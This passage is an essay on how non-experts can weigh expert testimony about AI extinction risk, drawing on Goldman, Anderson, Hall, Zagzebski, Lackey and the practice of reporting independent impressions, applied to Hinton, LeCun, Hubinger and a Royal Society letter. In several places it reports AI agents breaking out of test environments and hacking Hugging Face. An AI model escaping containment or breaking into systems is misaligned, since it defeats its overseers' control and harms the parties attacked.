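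Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could tell whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. People who repeatedly get such predictions right must know something that others don't. Nobody can build up such a record by forecasting extinction, and the 2022 forecasting tournament found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risk.

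Readers can still test more specific claims. LeCun says that incidents like OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face are "totally preventable", because the agents did what they were asked to do and the test environments were badly designed. If companies build much better test environments and their agents keep escaping, he will have been wrong about something important, but if the escapes stop, people should take his views on controlling AI more seriously. Developers who put the risk above 10 per cent could make their views testable too by saying what they expect to go wrong in the next year or two.

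### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned similar ideas into a procedure for ordinary citizens in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She asks three things about anyone who speaks on a scientific question:

- How expert are they? Anderson's ranking runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and those with relevant neighbouring skills, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders.
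- Are they honest? Signs of trouble include conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and misrepresenting opponents.
- Do they handle evidence responsibly? People who avoid peer review, refuse to share their data or keep repeating a claim without answering its critics do not.

The citizen then checks whether the people who pass these tests agree with one another. Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily do all this for global warming.

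Extinction risk is a harder case at almost every step. The ranking of experts depends on which field the question belongs to. LeCun is a leader in AI research, but Hubinger has worked much more on AI safety, and the mathematicians have related skills. Hubinger has a conflict of interest, but he has no data behind his number that he could share or withhold. Experts also dispute whether someone has answered their critics, since each side tends to think the other keeps repeating refuted arguments. A citizen would need some expertise to settle that dispute.

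The procedure stops at the last step because experts who pass the other tests disagree widely about the risk of extinction. But citizens can still use Anderson's method on parts of the question. Experts broadly agree that AI systems have become much better at mathematics. Even LeCun accepts that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and disputes only why they did it. A citizen can accept these claims with some confidence and leave the probability of extinction open.

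### How far to defer

Deferring to someone means adopting their credence because it is theirs, without assessing their reasons. Philosophers disagree about when this makes sense and how the person deferring should treat their own reasons.

In *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert. A database expert has more information than you do, and an analyst expert is better than you at judging what information supports. If a database expert has a credence of x in a claim, yours should be x too. With an analyst, you should adopt the credence she would have given your evidence. An analyst can therefore help even if she knows less than you do, but only after you have told her what you know.

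The signatories of the Royal Society letter are database experts on AI's progress in mathematics, meaning that they have information most readers lack, so a reader can adopt their confidence that the progress is real. On the danger to humanity, they are at best analysts of other people's published arguments, and before deferring to them a reader would need to know which arguments they considered.

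Hubinger's estimate combines his information with his analysis of it, so a mathematician who copied his number would be accepting both. Hubinger has seen evidence from inside Anthropic that the mathematician hasn't, but this doesn't make him better at weighing it. Hall's distinction suggests that the mathematician should ask for the information itself, such as how often tests of a model's behaviour fail, and weigh it separately.

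Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons, rather than be added to them, when you have good reason to think you are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out yourself. She models this view on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her main argument is that if the authority is right more often than you are, you will tend to do worse whenever you let your own reasons overrule it.

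In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who gives up all their own reasons has no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. A follower could keep believing a leader whose claims had become monstrous, because the follower would already have set aside every reason for doubt. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions, which are sometimes very strong reasons, alongside our other reasons.

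An illustrative calculation suggests when each of them is right. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, you do so 60 per cent of the time, and your errors are unrelated. When you disagree, the expert is right with probability 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86 per cent. You should follow the expert every time, as Zagzebski says. But your confidence in the expert's answer should be 86 per cent when you disagree and 93 per cent when you agree, so your own opinion still carries some information. If the expert is right only 60 per cent of the time and you are right 55 per cent of the time, the expert is right in only about 55 per cent of your disagreements, and you gain very little by replacing your reasons with the expert's.

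Judging whether a proof is correct resembles the first case, and a layperson who adopts the mathematicians' view loses almost nothing. Estimating extinction risk is closer to the second, because nobody has shown that they can do it much better than other careful people. Lackey's account therefore seems the better guide to the letter and to Hubinger's number. Zagzebski's condition is also hard to meet when eminent people disagree, because a reader would first need good reason to think that Hinton rather than LeCun is the authority, or the reverse.

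Deference also makes an endorsement less informative to other people. A mathematician who followed Zagzebski's advice, took Hubinger as an authority and signed a letter for that reason might be reasonable. But everyone else would learn from the signature only what Hubinger thought, because the mathematician would be passing on Hubinger's judgment without adding a separate one.

### Reporting two numbers

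People who listen to others can still provide useful evidence if they say what they thought beforehand. An independent impression is the credence a person would hold if they gave no weight to what others believe, and it usually differs from their final credence.

Suppose A studies the evidence and puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent. B studies it too and gets 2 per cent, but moves to 6 after hearing A's estimate. C hasn't studied the evidence and averages what A and B now say, which gives 8. D does the same with all three figures and also gets 8. Averaging is only a simple way to combine the estimates.

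| Person | Independent impression | What they say publicly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 6% |
| C | None | 8% |
| D | None | 8% |
| Average | 6% | 8% |

C and D meant to give A and B equal weight, which would have produced 6 per cent. But B's public figure was already an average of B's own estimate and A's, so A's opinion makes up three quarters of C and D's 8 per cent estimate and B's only a quarter. Four people seem to have estimates between 6 and 10 per cent, but only two of them looked at the evidence, and their conclusions differed fivefold.

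The problem in the example is that B did not mention the 2 per cent estimate. B had good reason to take A seriously, and 6 per cent may be a better guide to action than 2 per cent.

Much of the discussion of this practice has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often exchange probabilities. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis argued that people should usually defer heavily to experts but should distinguish their credence "by my lights" from their credence "all things considered". They could then develop an unpopular idea without claiming that it was probably right. Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) recommended that people say which of the two they are reporting. On his account, an independent impression can draw on other people's arguments and evidence, but not on the mere fact that they believe something.

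In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman recommended that committee members write down their positions before discussing an issue. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed why in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, and let some of them see other people's answers before revising their own. These students' answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. An outsider who saw only the final answers could have mistaken the students' agreement for a sign of accuracy.

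In 2024 Hinton said he thought the risk was above 50 per cent, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Someone who averages that second figure with his colleagues' estimates counts those colleagues twice and gives Hinton's own assessment little weight. Double counting can therefore make a group look either less or more worried than it is.

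Asking people to report their independent impression separately has drawbacks. They may not know what it is. Gowers, who keeps track of this better than most people, finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he worked out himself. Journalists could also choose which of the two numbers to report, and "Godfather of AI puts risk above 50 per cent" would make a better headline than a range that allows for everyone else's opinion. If someone has barely studied the subject, their impression may be mostly noise, and asking for it could encourage them to take it too seriously.

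Asking for impressions keeps opinions from being counted twice, but the same evidence can still be double counted. A and B could have taken the same mistaken argument from one book, so a reader also has to ask what each had read.

### Five questions in order

A non-specialist with an expert statement and half an hour to spare could ask these questions:

1. What exactly does the speaker assert?
2. What did the speaker see for themselves?
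3. Would they have said it if it were false?
4. Who declined to say it?
5. What did they copy it from?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. The original wording is usually easy to find and often asserts something weaker than the headline, in which case the other questions should be about the weaker claim. The evidence the speaker saw limits how much their opinion could have depended on the truth. The last two questions take the most research and often have no public answer.

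On *Newsnight*, Hinton claimed only that Hubinger's estimate is defensible. People can say that about a figure they don't share, and his own first assessment in 2024 was much higher. He had worked on neural networks for decades, but he left Google in 2023, so he presumably had little first-hand knowledge of the unreleased systems of 2026. He would quite probably have made the remark even if the target claim were false, because he had been warning of the danger for years and was unlikely to call a colleague's warning absurd.

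But even people who knew his views may learn a little from the remark. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within thirty years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 3.5 to 7 per cent per decade. By accepting more than 10 per cent within ten years as reasonable, he accepted a higher, or at least earlier, risk than he had given before. He evidently didn't copy his concern from Hubinger, since he had expressed it long before. But his figure of 10 to 20 per cent already included the opinions of people he knew, some of whom may work at the companies. LeCun presumably would have declined to make the same remark.

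The signatories of the Royal Society letter say they are extremely concerned about the pace of AI development and its implications. The progress they saw for themselves was in mathematics, so their statement about pace easily passes the third question. Their concern about the implications does less well, because many of them would probably have signed even if extinction were very unlikely for other reasons. Nobody outside the organisers seems to know how many Fellows declined to sign.

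The question about copying is the hardest one for the letter. Green expected some people to respond, "haven't we heard this before?" The subheading in Times Higher Education described the mathematicians' concern as "following existential risk warnings". The warnings did come first, but that doesn't establish whether they caused the concern. The signatories could settle this by each saying what probability of extinction they would have given on 8 September, the day before Hubinger's post, what they would give now, and what changed their mind.

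In the headline of Forlini's article, LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, but in the text he uses those words about the recent incidents with AI agents. On extinction, he says he isn't worried "at all". This is still more definite than "extreme concern", because someone who isn't worried at all must put the risk far below 10 per cent. LeCun's statement therefore contradicts the target claim more clearly than the mathematicians' letter supports it.

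LeCun also has decades of experience with neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist. His explanation of the incidents is specific, but part of it weakens his conclusion. He says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, they may also fail to contain more capable systems, even if containment is possible, which would make one of the steps towards extinction more likely.

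Yann LeCun would very probably have dismissed the danger from AI even if it were real. He has dismissed it for years, and when agents broke out of their test environments, as worried researchers had feared, he blamed the test environments. He does not seem to have copied his view from anyone. But a journalist who wants an eminent sceptic can always find one, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, do not share his scepticism.

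Both men's opinions therefore seem fairly insensitive to new evidence, so hearing either one should change a newcomer's estimate only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that Hinton would call Hubinger's estimate reasonable with probability 0.9 if the target claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, and that LeCun would dismiss the danger with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. A newcomer who starts at 20 per cent should move to about 24 after hearing only Hinton, or about 16 after hearing only LeCun. If the two men's errors are unrelated, a newcomer who hears both should end up back at 20 per cent.
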